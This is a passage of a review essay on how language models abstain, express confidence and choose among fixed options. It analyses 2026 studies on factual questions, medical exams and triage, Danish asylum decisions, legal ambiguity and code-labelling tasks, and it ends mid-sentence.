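Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a closer connection between abstention and doubt. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded their confidence. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain, and modelled the chance of abstaining as

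$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{confidence} + \beta_D\,\text{difficulty})$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When the expression in brackets is zero, the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, so the fitted equation gives the confidence threshold the model appears to use. Confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect roughly ten times as large as the alternatives they tested, such as the topic of the question.

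They also changed Gemma's activations during the test. Moving them towards a high-confidence pattern reduced abstention, and moving them the other way increased it. They derived the pattern from the difference between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the intervention may have acted directly on the abstention option as well as on confidence in the answer.

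The prompt could still have a strong effect. Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Such a warning can change how readily a model abstains, while the model's confidence still determines which questions it abstains on.

Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain, even on multiple-choice questions. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. When the right answer was listed, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, Claude Fable 5.1 abstained 36.1% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. So the small effect Ling and colleagues found on four-option questions doesn't apply to every model.

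The published rates imply that Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it answered and Terra on about 52%. Per 100 questions asked, that is roughly 34 right and 3 wrong for Astra, and 52 right and 48 wrong for Terra. If a right answer earns one point, Astra scores higher than Terra when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.4 points. But Astra abstained only 11.1 percentage points more often when the right answer was missing, so most of its abstentions were not a response to the missing option. Language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, and some answer keys may be wrong.

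If adding an "I don't know" option changes a small model's answer, the model may be uncertain, even if it never chooses that option. In *Second Guess* (2026), Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters each question twice, adding the option the second time. They kept an answer only if it stayed the same. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from 40.3% to 20.1%, but the method also withheld right answers to 9.3% of questions. These made up about a third of the withheld answers.

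The models hardly ever chose "I don't know". On one benchmark, Qwen switched 2 of its wrong answers to that option and 21 to other answers, right or wrong. Adding the option also moved the other answers to different positions. The study didn't include a repeat that only reshuffled the options, and such a repeat might have shown just as much instability.

### Stating the price of errors and abstentions

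If the right decision depends on costs, an obvious remedy is to put the costs in the prompt. Suppose a right answer earns $\alpha$ points, a wrong one loses $\beta$, and an abstention earns $\gamma$. (This $\alpha$ is a payoff, not the share of known answers above.) A model with confidence $p$ should answer when

$$p\alpha - (1-p)\beta \ge \gamma \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}$$

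In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that these values were 1, 1 and 0.4, which puts the threshold at 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers still asked for its best guess to check what it had withheld. The table shows results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

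| Model | Ordinary prompt: coverage | Selective accuracy | I-CALM: coverage | Selective accuracy | Forced guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 46.7% | 56.4% | 64.5% | 20% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 55.6% | 70.6% | 67.8% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% | 31.7% | 44.7% | 48.5% | 9% |

Forcing models to answer produced correct answers much less often here than on the logic questions. With GPT-5 mini, it would be worthwhile only if an abstention were more than 0.80 times as bad as an error. Obscure facts are hard to guess, whereas a guess about whether a conclusion is true has a 50% chance of being right.

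Simply permitting "I don't know" had less predictable effects. Gemini's results were almost the same as with the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell to 29%, and Llama answered only 0.2% of the questions. Asking GPT-5 mini for a confidence score prevented some of the excess caution. When the full prompt left out that request, the model's coverage fell from 56% to 25%.

The models didn't follow the payoff formula closely. Raising the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to 99.4%, but the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. This agrees with Wang and colleagues, who found that stated confidence stayed about the same as penalties rose. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a much larger effect, reducing the wrong share to 28.5%, although a model that maximised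 its points would then have answered no questions.

For GPT-5 mini, applying a cut-off to the model's stated confidence gave slightly higher selective accuracy than letting the model decide whether to answer under the full prompt (67.7% versus 64.5% at the same coverage). But the full prompt improved calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) over all questions of 0.104 instead of 0.172. For the other two models, I-CALM gave higher selective accuracy than the cut-off.

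Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 university-level maths questions. Their prompts stated penalties and told nine models to abstain if no valid option remained. The models still chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of responses, with GPT-5 at 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7%. Not knowing the answer explains only part of this, because the rate was still 8.6% to 45.5% on questions that each model had answered correctly in every earlier run.

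Changing the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points made almost no difference, but this isn't strong evidence of indifference to risk. Because a right answer was worth 4 points, the confidence needed to justify an answer rose only from 11% to 33%. A model that thought a valid option might remain could therefore reasonably guess under all three penalties.

The instructions had a larger effect. On the questions it had reliably solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option 31.2% of the time when told only about the penalty, and 32.5% when told to abstain if uncertain. The rate dropped to 9.1% when it was told that there might be no valid option. Telling the model to abstain if uncertain evidently didn't make it check whether the question had a valid answer.

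### Doubting the answer and doubting the question

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, separates the problem of whether the model's answer is correct from the problem of whether the question has an answer at all. Wagner tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on questions they answered correctly, questions they answered wrongly, and questions with no definite answer.

The models' confidence, based on token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. A probe of the models' internal activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, at 0.97 to 0.99. The probe placed questions that the models got wrong close to those they got right, and far from the unanswerable ones.

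Much of the probe's success came from the wording of the questions. A simple classifier using only the words reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions were often philosophical. Wagner therefore repeated the test with real questions from Reddit, some of which contained a false assumption. The word-based classifier fell to 0.59 and the probe to 0.69–0.73. Token-based confidence was near chance, at 0.50–0.58, so the models answered questions with false assumptions about as confidently as sound ones.

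*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that, in two small models, the internal directions for abstaining because a question was unclear partly overlapped with those for abstaining because the model lacked knowledge.

This distinction helps explain the logic results. When Ling, Liu and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown", the models answered in 94.6% to 100% of cases that the question was objectively unanswerable rather than too difficult. The questions were in fact answerable, but the models' explanation fits what the option meant. A model that fails to find a proof can easily conclude that none exists. Offering "the facts don't settle this" and "I couldn't work it out" as separate answers might make an abstention easier to interpret, but the study didn't test that.

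A model told to look for questions with false assumptions may still fail to recognise them. Wagner instructed Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions instead of answering. It challenged 74% of the questions that had one, but also 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner used the probe to decide which questions got that instruction, the rates fell to 42% and 14%. With equal numbers of each type, the share of justified challenges rose from 56% to 75%. Many of the corrections were still wrong or couldn't be confirmed.

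Wagner also tried a rule that answers only when the answer's score and the question's score both pass a threshold. For Llama, the test contained only 16 correct answers. The rule kept 12 of them (75%) while meeting separate limits on wrong answers and on answers to unanswerable questions. A threshold on answer confidence alone kept 5 (31%) under the same limits. A learned combination of the two scores kept 13.

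## Medical questions and triage with fixed answer options

Medical exams list a few possible answers to each question, and triage forms list a few levels of urgency. When a model picks from a fixed list, its choice doesn't show how unsure it is, and in medicine a wrong choice can delay treatment or send someone to hospital unnecessarily.

### Taking away the right answer

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) altered questions from three medical benchmarks to test whether models notice that the right answer is missing. MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams, MedQA comes from the US medical licensing exam, and the third set contains real cases from the JAMA medical journals, each with a question about what the doctor should do next.

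The researchers varied the number of distractors (plausible wrong options) from one to three, or up to four on MedQA. They also replaced the right answer with an option to decline the others, worded as a rejection ("None of the above"), an admission of ignorance ("I don't know") or a request for help ("I need assistance"). They tested 17 models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows results with three distractors, when the models answered without written reasoning.

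| Questions | Average accuracy, right answer listed | Average choosing "None of the above", right answer removed | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 59.3% | 32.1% | 9.7% (Gemma 3 1B) | 57.7% (Qwen3 14B) |
| MedQA | 62.0% | 38.4% | 6.3% (Gemma 3 1B) | 78.2% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| JAMA cases | 52.5% | 26.0% | 7.3% (Gemma 3 1B) | 50.7% (GPT-5.2) |

Guo and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 in their discussion as the model that abstained least, but their detailed results show that it abstained most on the JAMA cases. It still chose a wrong option in about half of those cases.

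Models chose "None of the above" less often as the number of distractors grew. The researchers take this as a loss of caution, but a longer list also makes any one option less likely to come up by chance. On the JAMA cases:

| Distractors | Random pick | Average accuracy | Average "None of the above" | GPT-5.2 accuracy | GPT-5.2 "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 71.1% | 55.8% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
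| 2 | 33.3% | 59.3% | 36.8% | 83.8% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 52.5% | 26.0% | 78.5% | 50.7% |

The average rate stays within six points of random picking throughout, so random picking is enough to explain most of its fall. GPT-5.2 did much better than chance, but its rate fell by 33 points while its accuracy fell by only 11.5.

Guo and colleagues call the gap between accuracy and abstention the *humility deficit* and report that it grows with model size. On the JAMA cases with three distractors, it rose from 23 to 39 points between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models but stayed between 23 and 26 points across the four Qwen3 models. A small deficit does not necessarily indicate caution. The smallest Llama model had a deficit of 0.4 points because it performed at about chance on both tasks.

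The design also can't show whether a model abstains too much. No question included both the right answer and an option to abstain, so a model that always chose "None of the above" would have scored perfectly on abstention.

The wording of the opt-out option made a large difference. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. The average rates across all 17 models followed the same order on all three benchmarks. Guo and colleagues suggest that models avoid options that give them less authority, but they didn't test this explanation. A simpler explanation is that the three options mean different things. When the right option is missing, "None of the above" is a correct answer, while a model that knows the missing diagnosis would be wrong to answer "I don't know".

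The researchers then offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together. They told the models to choose the first if they could rule out every option and the second if they were unsure. On average, the models chose "I don't know" on 5% to 9% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-5.2 did so on less than 1%.

On average, adding "I don't know" reduced wrong choices from about 62% to 52% on MedQA and from 74% to 71% on the JAMA cases. The paper's abstract reports an increase, but that happened only for some models. For GPT-5.2, wrong choices rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA, and with 400 questions per benchmark, changes that small could easily be due to chance.

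### Mixing questions with and without a right option

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested models on questions with and without a right answer among the options. They took 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a set of exam questions from African medical schools, and removed the right option from half of each set. They shuffled the altered and unaltered questions together and didn't tell the models which ones had been altered.

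Both of their prompts allowed the model to abstain. The second, a safety prompt, required it to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table shows how often each model chose an option when none was correct.

| Model | MedQA, ordinary prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, ordinary prompt | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
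| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Average | 71% | 47% | 70% | 48% |

Grok 3 improved most, but it lost accuracy on the questions that still had a right answer. For the other four models, the safety prompt reduced unwarranted answers by about 18 points on average and lowered accuracy on questions with a right answer by only 1.0 point. If avoiding a wrong answer matters as much as losing a right one, the prompt is worth using once about 5% of questions lack a right option. If wrong answers matter more, that percentage is lower.

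These rates are much higher than the 9.9% to 52.2% that Kim and Jung found after removing the right answer from maths questions. The subject probably explains part of the difference. A wrong number in a maths problem is wrong whatever the other options are, but many medical questions ask for the best next step or the most likely diagnosis. When the best option is removed, the second best may still look reasonable, and some of the "unwarranted" answers may be second-best options like these.

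The models also gave a confidence from 0 to 1 with each answer, but Handler and colleagues don't report how it compared with accuracy, so the experiment measures commitment but not calibration.

The same five models also gave unwarranted answers when they had no fixed list of options. They replied in free text to 861 health conversations, under an ordinary prompt that asked for a clear and direct response. When physicians had judged that more information was needed but nothing suggested danger, the models answered without asking for that information 73% to 96% of the time. When the situation might have been urgent, they gave advice without proper escalation in only 5% to 36% of cases. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall rate of unwarranted answers, but it was also the main judge of all the responses, including its own.

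### A "confidence" score that counts direct answers

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support*, asked nine models 50 yes-or-no questions about breast cancer guidelines, three times each. They called an answer "confident" if it gave an explicit yes or no, and "nonconfident" if the model needed further prompting to give one.

This measures decisiveness, or more precisely coverage on the first ask, not calibration. The table shows the published scores converted to percentages.

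| Model | Direct yes or no ("confident") | Final answer right | Questions with three identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 93% | 92% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 91% | 93% | 90% |
| ChatGPT-4o mini | 86% | 93% | 92% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 84% | 97% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% | 86% | 96% |
| ChatGLM | 66% | 73% | 72% |
| Tongyi Qianwen 2.5 | 54% | 85% | 86% |
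| Ernie Bot 3.5 | 50% | 67% | 82% |

Across the nine models, decisiveness and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.80, mainly because ChatGLM and Ernie Bot are low on both. But decisiveness does not reliably predict the accuracy of any one model. The two Claude models were equally accurate, although one gave a direct answer 15 percentage points more often. Tongyi Qianwen was less decisive than ChatGLM but 13 points more accurate.

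The accuracy figures include answers that the models gave only after a second request. When a response was ambiguous or poorly argued, the researchers asked the model again. If the new response was still unsatisfactory, two senior physicians decided whether it amounted to a yes or a no. The study doesn't report accuracy separately for these answers, so it doesn't show whether pressing the models to commit produced accurate ones.

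The totals set a lower limit on how many hedged answers ended up correct. Tongyi Qianwen gave 150 answers, of which 81 were direct and 128 ended up correct. Even if all 81 direct answers were correct, at least 47 of the 69 hedged answers (68%) must have been too. The second request may account for some of these, since the researchers also asked again when they found the reasoning flawed.

Jiang and colleagues interpret Ernie Bot's low "confidence" as a weaker ability to process medical problems. They also acknowledge that experts can show their expertise by admitting uncertainty, in which case the score penalises a sign of expertise.

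Both Claude models gave the same answer all three times to every question and were right 92% of the time (last column of the table). Each must therefore have been right three times on 46 questions and wrong three times on the other four, so asking again would not have exposed those errors.

### What ten repeats revealed

Repeats were more informative in a study of care-seeking advice. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 ChatGPT models 45 real cases that people had described online. Each model saw each case ten times and had to classify it as an emergency, as needing a non-urgent visit to a doctor, or as suitable for self-care. Two physicians had set the correct level of care for each case.

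Accuracy ranged from 44% for GPT-4.1-nano to 74% for o1-mini. Always recommending a non-urgent visit would have been right 67% of the time, because 30 of the 45 cases called for one. Nine of the models did not recommend self-care in any of the 13 cases where it was appropriate.

Across ten runs of each of 45 cases, o4-mini-high was right every time on 21, wrong every time on 4, and inconsistent on the other 20. A single answer per case would have hidden this inconsistency. On the 13 cases where self-care was the right advice, the model recommended it in 48% of runs, and at least once for 10 of the cases, so whether a patient was told to see a doctor or to wait often depended on the run.

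The repeated runs also revealed a risk in one of the two emergencies. GPT-5 missed it in two of ten runs without reasoning and three of ten with reasoning, while every model recognised the other emergency in every run. A majority vote would have returned "emergency" both with and without reasoning, hiding these misses, but a patient who asked once would have had a 20% to 30% chance of being told that the case was less urgent.

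Kopka and colleagues compared several ways to combine the ten answers. Majority voting lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points. Taking the highest urgency lowered it by 6 points, and taking the lowest raised it by 4, because most of the models' errors overstated the urgency. But the lowest-urgency rule would have turned GPT-5's few misses into a definite failure to recognise the emergency, and the researchers advise patients not to use this rule.

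Two emergencies are far too few to judge how well models recognise them. By contrast, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* used 50 cases, half of which needed immediate emergency care. It reports 89% accuracy for its six models, with most of the confusion between routine appointments and watching symptoms at home. A single accuracy figure from each study would mostly reflect its mix of cases.

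### Too little care and too much

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, avoided this problem by counting *under-triage* (recommending less urgent care than the patient needs) separately from *over-triage* (recommending more). They asked three models 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 of which described emergencies. The models answered in free text, and physicians assigned each answer to one of five levels of urgency.

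| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or acceptable urgency | 88.7% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Over-triage, of 150 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Under-triage, of 150 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| Under-triage among emergencies, of 50 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Advice differed in an important way on repeat, of 150 | 9 | 16 | 23 |

The three models over-triaged about equally often. They differed mostly in how often they under-triaged, which is the more dangerous error. A single accuracy score would not show this.

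The last row comes from asking each model every question again in a new conversation about ten days later. In 1 to 5 pairs of answers per model, the second answer directly contradicted the first. Xiao and colleagues point out that two consistent answers can both be unsafe.

### One letter in place of a plan

The physicians in that study had to reduce each written answer to one triage level, which can change the result. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) had the model itself choose one of four letters, which stood for levels of care from home monitoring to immediate emergency care. They found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The figure comes from four case descriptions, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each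 in 16 versions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested other models with different answer formats. In their first experiment, on an asthma case, some models did much worse when they had to answer with a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency letter in 0 of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs with letters and in all 25 with free answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

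The second experiment used all 60 of the original case descriptions and six models, and the overall effect was reversed.

| Format | Acceptable urgency, 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and answer form, with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

In one emergency, a patient had symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results. When the models had to choose one letter, they chose immediate emergency care in all 12 runs. In free text, they typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or testing was impossible. The language models grading these answers often scored them as recommending care within 24 to 48 hours, which counts as under-triage.

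About 60% of all the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A four-letter scale can't record such conditions, so whichever letter the model or the grader chooses leaves out what would change the advice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't fully separate a change in the models' advice from a change in how the graders scored it, because the models wrote a new answer for each format. But the reversal between their two experiments shows that fixed options don't always push triage towards too little care.

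### When a missed emergency costs 20 times a needless visit

Suppose that missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as sending someone to hospital needlessly. The ratio is only an assumption for this example. By the threshold rule from the first section, a patient should go if the risk of an emergency is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+20} \approx 0.048$$

or about 5%. A forced label that names the likelier outcome stays at "not an emergency" until the risk reaches 50%. It therefore gives the wrong action for every patient between 5% and 50%. At a risk of 10%, for example, staying at home has an expected cost of 0.10 × 20 = 2, while going to hospital has an expected cost of 0.90.

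Now take 1,000 patients whose risks the model knows exactly:

| Risk of an emergency | Patients | Emergencies | Action under the "most likely" label | Action under the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | Stay at home | Stay at home |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | Stay at home | Go |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | Stay at home | Go |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | Go | Go |

The label gives the wrong action for the 450 patients in the two middle groups. With a needless visit costing 1 and a missed emergency costing 20, the totals are:

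| Rule | Emergencies missed | Needless visits | Total cost | Patients whose action matched the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most likely" label | 80 | 10 | 1,610 | 91% |
| 5% threshold | 5 | 385 | 485 | 61% |
| Send everyone | 0 | 880 | 880 | 12% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but the label has by far the highest accuracy and cost. Even sending everyone to hospital would have a lower cost.

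On the respiratory cases, ChatGPT-5.5 made 8 over-triage errors and missed 4 emergencies. Under the same weights, if each over-triage error counts as one needless visit, the missed emergencies count ten times as much in total as the over-triage errors. For Grok 4.1, the ratio is 20 to 1.

Asking for the label repeatedly may not recover the lost information. If the model always names the more likely outcome, a patient with a 10% risk gets "not an emergency" ten times out of ten. The unanimous vote would look reassuring, and a program that refers cases to a doctor only when the answers are divided would not flag this one.

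If the model answers "emergency" in 10% of its runs, at least one of ten independent runs will do so with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A majority vote would almost always discard that answer, while taking the most urgent answer from the ten runs would keep it. Taking the most urgent answer lowered accuracy in the care-seeking study, but accuracy counts a needless visit and a missed emergency as equal errors.

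An urgency level can reflect the harm of each possible error as well as which outcome is most likely. A cautious model may recommend the emergency department at a 10% risk because it judges a missed emergency to be worse than an unnecessary visit, and this could explain some apparent over-triage. But a clinic that weighs those harms differently couldn't adjust the threshold from the urgency level alone.

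A probability would allow that adjustment, but only if it is accurate at the low end of the scale. Suppose the model assigns a 2% risk to the 300 patients whose actual risk is 10%. They would all fall below the threshold and stay home, and the total cost would rise from 485 to 815. If the model's other estimates were exact, its expected calibration error would be 0.024, which is excellent by the standards of most studies in the earlier sections.

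## Forced labels on cases where experts disagree

Someone can eventually check a triage decision against whether the patient had an emergency, but some labels have no such outcome. Two lawyers may read the same ruling and disagree about whether the court believed a witness, because the text is ambiguous or the category's boundary is unclear. Asking a model again shows how much its answers vary, but it can't make the ruling clearer.

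Disagreement among experts limits how accurate a single label can be. If 60% of experts would label a case "positive" and 40% "negative", the best label, "positive", agrees with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time. A model that gives this label with 95% confidence is overconfident by 35 points, even though most experts would choose the same label.

### Asylum decisions and the experts' own doubts

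When the Danish Immigration Service rejects an asylum application, the case goes automatically to the Refugee Appeals Board. In *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could label the Board's written decisions for legal research. The label is "positive" if the Board accepted the core of the applicant's account, "negative" if the Board rejected it, and "absent" if the Board didn't assess credibility.

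The outcome of a case does not reliably indicate its label, because the Board may believe an applicant's whole story but find no risk of persecution. In 41.5% of the cases, the Board either made no credibility assessment or reached an outcome that went against its assessment.

The RAB-Cred dataset contains 273 decisions. Two experts in refugee law developed the labelling rules on 73 of them, then independently labelled the other 200. They disagreed on four, which a third expert settled. The experts also rated their confidence as low, medium or high, once for whether the decision contained a credibility assessment and once for whether the assessment was positive or negative. They were more often unsure about the first question.

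The researchers tried 21 open-weight models, with 3 to 35 billion parameters, on 70 of the first 73 decisions. Each model got 30 prompts, combining six sets of background instructions with five ways of posing the question. The five best models, each with its three best prompts, then labelled the 200 test decisions. For most models, the software restricted the final answer to the permitted labels, so those models could not reply that they were unsure.

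The 15 combinations of model and prompt were right on 86.5% to 94.5% of the test decisions, and their majority vote was right on 96%. The errors were concentrated in cases that the experts found doubtful. In every case where fewer than three-quarters of the combinations were right, at least one expert had recorded low or medium confidence. The models may still have labelled most of the doubtful cases correctly.

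Both experts had been highly confident in three of the four cases where they disagreed, so their confidence also gave no sign of the ambiguity. At least 12 of the 15 combinations must have matched the final label in those three cases, so looking for a large split among the models would not have identified them either.

Disagreement among the models was still a useful warning. All 15 combinations were right on 144 decisions and gave the same wrong label to one. A program that accepted unanimous labels and sent the rest to an expert would have labelled 72.5% of the decisions with one error. The expert would have received the other 55, though the majority label was already correct for 48 of them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest such a system.

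The one unanimous error concerned an Afghan man who had grown up in Iran. The Board accepted that he had never lived in Afghanistan and had adopted a Western lifestyle, and all 15 combinations chose "positive". The experts had chosen "absent" because they saw the decision as mainly about his future risk. In another case, the Board rejected a man's claim by referring to its decision about his mother, whose account it had not believed. Fourteen of the 15 combinations chose "negative", but the experts again chose "absent".

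Neither expert had been highly confident about either case, and one of them reconsidered both labels after seeing the models' answers. But phi-4, the most accurate model, stated 90% confidence on the first case and 95% on the second. Two cases are too few to judge phi-4's calibration, but someone who saw only its label and confidence would not have known that the experts had doubts.

The same expert reviewed all eight errors in the majority vote. Four were acceptable alternatives, two were understandable mistakes, and two were unacceptable. Counting all eight as errors treats a debatable reading and a serious misreading as equally bad.

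### When the law gives no single answer

A legal question can remain open even for someone who knows all the relevant law. *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (Nanda, Marcos and Veiga, 2026) discusses three treaties that cover genetic material from marine life. In its example, researchers collect samples both inside a country's waters and on the high seas, using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. A company later develops a product from the data.

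One treaty clearly requires states to give notice before collection starts, but who must share the profits with the community is much less clear. The treaty that protects traditional knowledge doesn't extend to the high seas, and the high seas treaty doesn't settle how the two relate. A model that names one rule presents a contested legal choice as settled law.

Nanda and colleagues distinguish conflict between rules from ordinary model uncertainty. More data or a better model may help if a model hasn't learned a rule, but if the rules themselves conflict, even a perfectly informed reader would find no single answer. That reader could be highly confident that the question is open, so low confidence in one answer describes the problem poorly. Repeated sampling may not reveal the conflict either, because a model can produce the same reading every time.

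They want legal systems to have three kinds of output: a definite answer, a list of competing obligations, and a warning that relevant rules may be missing. Their experiment mainly supports the warning, because the best of four models found only 53% of the relevant treaty provisions across 15 questions. This shows that models fail to find relevant law, but not how often the law is indeterminate or whether a model could recognize when it is.

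Courts and agencies must still decide cases on which experts disagree. The Danish Board can't leave an appeal open and has to uphold the rejection, overturn it or send the case back. Nanda and colleagues accept that the law is expected to produce consistent consequences in each case, but argue that people with legal authority should choose between the readings.

I think the reply justifies a final decision by the institution, but not a forced label from a model that advises it. Institutions can also decide without hiding their doubts. Some of the Danish decisions state that only a majority of the Board supported a finding, and rules about the burden of proof determine who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A one-word label from a model shows neither the disagreement nor the rule used to settle the case. The reply is stronger when a program must act without anyone reviewing its output,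 but the program's designers then need to choose a default for open cases instead of leaving that choice to the model.

### Error rates on clear and doubtful items

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) directly compares clear and doubtful items. In the main study, the researchers look for factors, such as an applicant's religion, that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. To do this at scale, they needed other models to judge whether each explanation cited a given factor as a reason.

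Two of the researchers checked this step by labelling 100 examples themselves. They marked each factor as clearly cited, maybe cited, maybe not cited or clearly not cited, then reduced the four labels to yes or no. The table compares five models' labels with the human labels.

| Model | Error rate, 21 doubtful items | Error rate, 79 clear items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 6.3% |
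| GPT-5-mini | 33.3% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 23.8% | 5.1% |

Every model's error rate was more than three times as high on the doubtful items as on the others. But there were only 21 doubtful items, so each model's rate on them is very uncertain. The 95% interval is roughly 11% to 45% for GPT-4.1-mini and 28% to 68% for Claude, so the order of the models on these items means little.

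The human labels are also least reliable on these items. The published agreement figures imply that the two researchers disagreed on about 13 of the 100 examples, and a majority vote can't break a tie between two people. Some of the models' "errors" are probably defensible readings. To make no errors on the doubtful items, a model would have to match the researchers' guesses as well as their firm judgments.

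### An "unclear" label that models seldom used

Offering a label for doubtful cases doesn't guarantee that models will use it. Härtel (2026), in *Agentic Repository Mining*, had models classify software projects and changes to their code in four tasks. The models could answer "unclear" in every set-up except one, which tested whether they had memorised the labels. Of the 648 items, 86 had the reference label "unclear".

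When the models received a prepared set of material about each item, Llama 3.3 70B answered "unclear" 9% of the time, Mistral Large 3 did so 2% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1%. In three other set-ups, where a model could search the project's files itself, it gave that answer zero, one and three times in 648 answers. This is the opposite of what happened on the logic questions, where models overused "Unknown".

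Llama's "unclear" answers were somewhat informative. Of the 59 it gave, 17 (29%) matched the reference label, although only 13% of the items it answered had "unclear" as their reference label. Claude, working from the prepared material, answered "unclear" six times, and none of those answers matched the reference label.

Some of the models' definite answers weren't overconfident, because the reference labels were "unclear" for reasons that didn't apply to the models. In one task, the original labels came from people who had seen less of the surrounding discussion than the models did. In another, Härtel used "unclear" for lines of code on which fewer than 75% of the original annotators agreed. Each annotator may have chosen a definite category, so a model that did the same was behaving like an individual annotator.

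Härtel also examined 100 cases in which at least two set-ups disagreed with the reference label. In 40 of them, the task definition was ambiguous and more than one label was defensible. For example, tidying up test code could count as either "test" or "refactoring". The reference label needed changing in another 37 cases, and the models were plainly wrong in only 17. Rewriting the definitions would help with the ambiguous cases, but asking the models again would not.

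A missing label doesn't always mean that the model was uncertain. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts about elections by type of manipulation. The share recorded as "Inconclusive" was 1.4% with a plain prompt and 52.9% with a prompt that included examples. Replies in a format that the program couldn't read made up 70.8% of the "Inconclusive" results with examples, so most of the increase didn't reflect uncertainty.

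### What forced comparisons do to learned priorities

People also face forced choices when they help design automated decision rules. A researcher might ask someone which of two patients should get a kidney, repeat this with many pairs, and use the answers to estimate how much weight the person gives to factors such as age and medical need. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) simulates what happens when the person can't decide but has to answer anyway.

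Each simulated person had five priorities with weights $w_j$ that added up to 1. Let $d_j$ be the first option's advantage over the second on priority $j$, which is negative if the second option is better. Two sums describe the comparison:

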